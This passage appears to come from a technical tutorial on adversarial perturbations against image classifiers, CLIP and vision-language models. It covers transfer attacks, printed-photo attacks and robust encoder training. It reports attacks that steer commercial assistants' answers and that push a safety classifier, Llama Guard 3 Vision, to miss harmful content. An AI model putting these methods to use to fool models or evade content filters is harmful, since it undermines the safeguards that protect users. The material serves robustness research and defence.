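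Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1, in arbitrary units. The basic method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With momentum at μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time. Momentum therefore favours directions that raise the loss at many points along the path. Such directions are more likely to raise the loss on another network too. Dong and colleagues reported that attacks with momentum transferred better than either FGSM or the basic method.

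### Why transfer tests use 16/255

Transfer improves with the budget even after the attack on the surrogate has stopped improving. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the hidden network grew by more than 20%. The same effect appears in the four-pixel example between ε = 0.125 and ε = 0.15.

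An attacker who relies on transfer therefore has a reason to use the largest change that people will tolerate. Kurakin and colleagues capped ε at 16/255 to keep the noise slight, and later work on transfer often kept that budget. White-box attacks on ImageNet customarily use 4/255, so a transfer rate at 16/255 can't be compared directly with a robust accuracy at 4/255.

### Reaching a chosen label on a hidden model

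A targeted attack is harder to transfer, because the chosen label has to beat every other label on the hidden model too.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, trained a network to produce targeted perturbations. The network takes the picture to alter and a picture of the target class, and outputs a perturbation that makes the surrogate's internal activations resemble those for the target picture. They trained it on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800, with an epsilon of 16/255. The table gives the results with VGG19, an older convolutional network, as the surrogate.

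| Model under attack | Images given the target label |
|---|---|
| VGG19 (the surrogate) | 62.9% |
| EfficientNet | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 30.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.1% |
| DeiT | 12.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 8.9% |
| ViT | 5.7% |
| Inception v3 | 4.1% |

The average success rate across the eight hidden models is 19%, compared with 8% for the best earlier method in the same test. All eight, like the surrogate, were trained on ImageNet. When Gonçalves and colleagues attacked models trained on photographs of 200 bird species, the success rate was 6% to 13%, well above the 0.5% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10 it was 9% to 13%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a perturbation with no effect would score 10% if the average includes images that already belong to the target class. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore little evidence of transfer.

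The success rate can depend on the target as much as on the hidden model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP as the only surrogate for many different classifiers. CLIP, first released by OpenAI, is a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. To classify a picture, the software compares its vector with those of texts such as "a photo of a hen", treats the similarities as logits, and picks the closest text.

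Their method computes a single perturbation for a target word and adds it unchanged to every image. Replacing an image's own label with the target word shifts CLIP's text vector in some direction, and the method looks for a perturbation that shifts the image vectors in the same direction. During the search, it randomly rotates, moves and rescales the images and covers parts of them. Without these random changes, the success rate on ImageNet fell from between 63% and 85%, depending on the architecture, to between 0.4% and 12%, which supports the idea that attacks overfit to their surrogate.

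The next table shows how often classifiers gave the target label at a budget of 32/255, averaged over seven families of architecture.

| Dataset | Target | Average success | Lowest and highest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Hen | 69.7% | 40.8%, 85.1% |
| ImageNet | Sombrero | 69.1% | 45.8%, 88.2% |
| ImageNet | Jeans | 67.0% | 41.5%, 88.9% |
| ImageNet | Amphibious vehicle | 64.4% | 39.5%, 80.2% |
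| ImageNet | Labrador retriever | 23.0% | 17.1%, 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Bicycle | 93.6% | 85.0%, 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiger | 89.1% | 80.5%, 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Motorcycle | 86.5% | 80.5%, 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cup | 78.7% | 63.7%, 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Road | 40.5% | 14.6%, 93.1% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that models recognise some classes by colours or broad shapes that a small perturbation can't easily imitate. For the Labrador, competition from ImageNet's many other dog breeds may also matter, since the label was among the top five answers 63.4% of the time.

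The paper's main results use hen as the target on ImageNet and bicycle on CIFAR-100, which were the easiest of the five targets on each dataset. Averaged over all five, the success rate is 58.6% on ImageNet and 77.7% on CIFAR-100. Picking the easiest targets was probably accidental, because the main target is class number 8 in every dataset.

At a smaller budget of 16/255, average success with hen drops to 30.4%. An earlier method reached 28.5% using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as its surrogate, so at this budget the main advantage of the CLIP attack is that it doesn't need a surrogate trained on the same data as the hidden model. Adversarial training also makes models harder to attack. On CIFAR-10 at 32/255, thirteen defended models from RobustBench gave the target label on 15% to 30% of images, compared with over 90% for most ordinary models.

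### Printed pictures and a phone camera

An attacker who can't feed a file to the model may still be able to put a picture in front of its camera. In "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World", Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations still work after being photographed. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a Nexus 5X phone in ordinary indoor light. They held the camera roughly straight but did not otherwise control the angle or distance. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software straighten the photo and crop out the individual pictures, which Inception v3 then classified.

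They define the destruction rate as the share of adversarial images that stop working:

destruction rate = (images right when clean, wrong after the attack, right again in the photo) / (images right when clean, wrong after the attack)

The table gives the results for 102 randomly chosen images per attack, with ε = 16.

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photos of attacked prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
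|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attacks rank in the same order as they do for transfer between networks. The least-likely attack left almost no image file correctly classified, but when the images were printed and photographed, it lowered accuracy by only 11 points relative to clean prints. FGSM lost almost none of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photographing are more likely to erase.

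The samples are small. FGSM's destruction rate was measured on about 50 images, so its margin of error is roughly 9 points, but the gaps between the three attacks are larger than chance would explain. Smaller perturbations survived less often, and at ε = 2 the destruction rate was 61.1% for FGSM and 71.7% for the basic iterative method.

In a second test, the researchers used only images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing, as an attacker who could check the results first would do. FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but the basic iterative method's rose to 60.0% and the least-likely attack's to 87.5%. For the iterative attacks, the high-confidence images were therefore less likely to keep fooling the network once printed and photographed, perhaps because these attacks had reached high confidence by fitting exact pixel values.

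To find out which part of the process makes the attacks fail, they applied simple changes to 1,000 attacked images on a computer. Changing the brightness or contrast undid the attack in fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid it in up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples.

None of the three attacks took the camera into account, so Kurakin and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what an attack designed for the camera could achieve. Averaging the gradient over random changes to the image, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences, should make a perturbation more likely to still work after the image is photographed.

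### Attacking CLIP itself

For a model with both an image and a text encoder, the attacker can use similarity as the loss. If φ is the image encoder, τ the text encoder and t a text such as "a photo of a dog", the untargeted attack is

minimise cos(φ(x + δ), τ(t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The budget still applies to the pixels. This loss ignores the other labels, which can make the attack weaker than it looks. If the similarity to "dog" falls from 0.30 to 0.24 while the similarity to "cat" falls from 0.25 to 0.22, the attack has lowered its loss, but the answer is still "dog". A margin loss would avoid this problem.

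In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) ran PGD with this loss on CLIP and on DiffCLIP, a version of CLIP that uses differential attention. Attention is the step in which a transformer computes weights for how much each part of the input should influence the others. To cancel irrelevant detail, differential attention computes two sets of these weights and subtracts λ times the second from the first.

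The subtraction can also amplify a perturbation. If the gradients of the two sets have the same length and point in opposite directions, the gradient of their difference is 1 + λ times as long as either. With the usual starting value of λ, 0.8, it would be 1.8 times as long. DiffCLIP was more vulnerable than CLIP at every budget tested on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, but only slightly more vulnerable on ImageNet.

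The effect was clearer in small one-layer transformers that Takahashi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Raising the starting value of λ from 0.5 to 0.8 barely changed clean accuracy (86.1% to 87.0%), but it roughly doubled the share of answers that PGD changed at 1/255, or one brightness step, from 40.7% to 85.0%. In deeper models the ordering reversed at this budget, and models with differential attention withstood PGD better than ordinary ones.

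### When the output is a sentence

A vision-language model receives an image x and a question q and writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The loss for an answer y₁, y₂, … adds up the losses for its tokens:

L = −Σₖ ln p(yₖ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

If the right answer is "two dogs" and the model gives "two" a probability of 0.8 and then "dogs" 0.9, the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the right answer, and a targeted attack lowers the loss of a sentence the attacker has chosen. Both attacks change only the image, within its budget, and leave the question fixed, so PGD needs no change except the new loss.

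The success of an untargeted attack is harder to judge, because many different answers can be correct. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions about photographs. They counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the answers people had given, contained one of them, or was contained in one. Taken literally, this rule accepts "I do not know" when the right answer is "no", because "not" contains "no", so it may count some successful attacks as failures.

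PGD lowered the accuracy of both models. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell by less, particularly at large budgets. This is limited evidence of robustness, because it had less accuracy to lose. The budgets also ranged from 2/255 up to at least 128/255. The largest are enough to turn every picture grey, and a model that still answers correctly at that size is guessing from the question. Both models also ran in 16-bit precision, which can't represent positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so some small gradients may have been rounded to zero.

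Other evaluations that Fox and colleagues review found large effects at small budgets. Schlarmann and Hein could control the captions of OpenFlamingo, another open model, with changes of 1/255. Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 Vision, a classifier for harmful content, misclassified 21% of harmful material without an attack and 70% under PGD at 8/255. A 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that neither a higher image resolution nor a larger language model made image-and-text models more robust.

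Companies keep the weights of their commercial models private, so attacks on these models depend on perturbations transferring from other models. Xu and colleagues perturbed 100 images towards "hen" with an epsilon of 16/255, submitted them to three AI assistants from 2023 and 2024, and asked each assistant to name what was in the picture.

| What the answer named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
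|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The true object and the hen | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the hen as an unnatural overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the true object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

They count the first two rows as successes, which gives success rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. Under the stricter standard used for classifiers, only the first row counts, and the rate for GPT-4o is 16%. The test used one prompt and one target, which was the target that had transferred best on ImageNet. Newer models have since replaced all three assistants.

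### Repairing the image encoder

Many open vision-language models, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder and pass its output to a language model. A more robust encoder could therefore protect all of them. In 2024 Schlarmann and colleagues trained one with the objective

minimise over φ: Σ [ max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. This is adversarial training with a different target. Instead of giving the right label, the new encoder has to give the attacked image the vector that the old encoder gave the clean one. It needs no labels, and because the vectors keep their meaning, the language model can use the new encoder without retraining.

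Under attacks with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, models with the new encoder kept much of their ability to caption images and answer questions, while models with the original encoder lost nearly all of it. The models with the new encoder did somewhat worse on clean images, as adversarially trained classifiers do.

### Why words have no small ε

Image files also store discrete values, but the steps between them are small. A budget of 8 gives most pixel values 17 options, and the attacker can treat the range as continuous and round at the end.

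Text can't be changed in such fine steps. A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a vector, and the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. But only the vectors in the vocabulary correspond to text. If the budget ε is smaller than the distance from a token's vector to its nearest neighbour, the attacker can't change the token at all. With a larger budget, the smallest possible change is a whole token, which may change the meaning a lot, as when "now" becomes "not".

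The natural budget for text is therefore a count, like L0 for images. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of ways to replace exactly k tokens in a text of n tokens is

C(n, k) · (V − 1)ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 320,000 ways to replace one token and 46 billion ways to replace two. The gradient can suggest which replacements look promising, but it describes only tiny movements, and every replacement is a jump. A text attack therefore has to search among whole tokens and test candidates on the model.

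The alternative is to perturb the vectors directly, inside a ball of radius ε, so that PGD works as it does on pixels. The perturbed vectors usually match no sequence of tokens, so a user who can only send text can't enter them. Researchers with access to a model's internals can use them for testing or adversarial training.

According to Fox and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that existing text attacks often failed on language models trained to refuse harmful requests, while small changes to an image could still control models that also accept pictures. Carlini and colleagues attributed the text failures to weak attacks rather than robust models.
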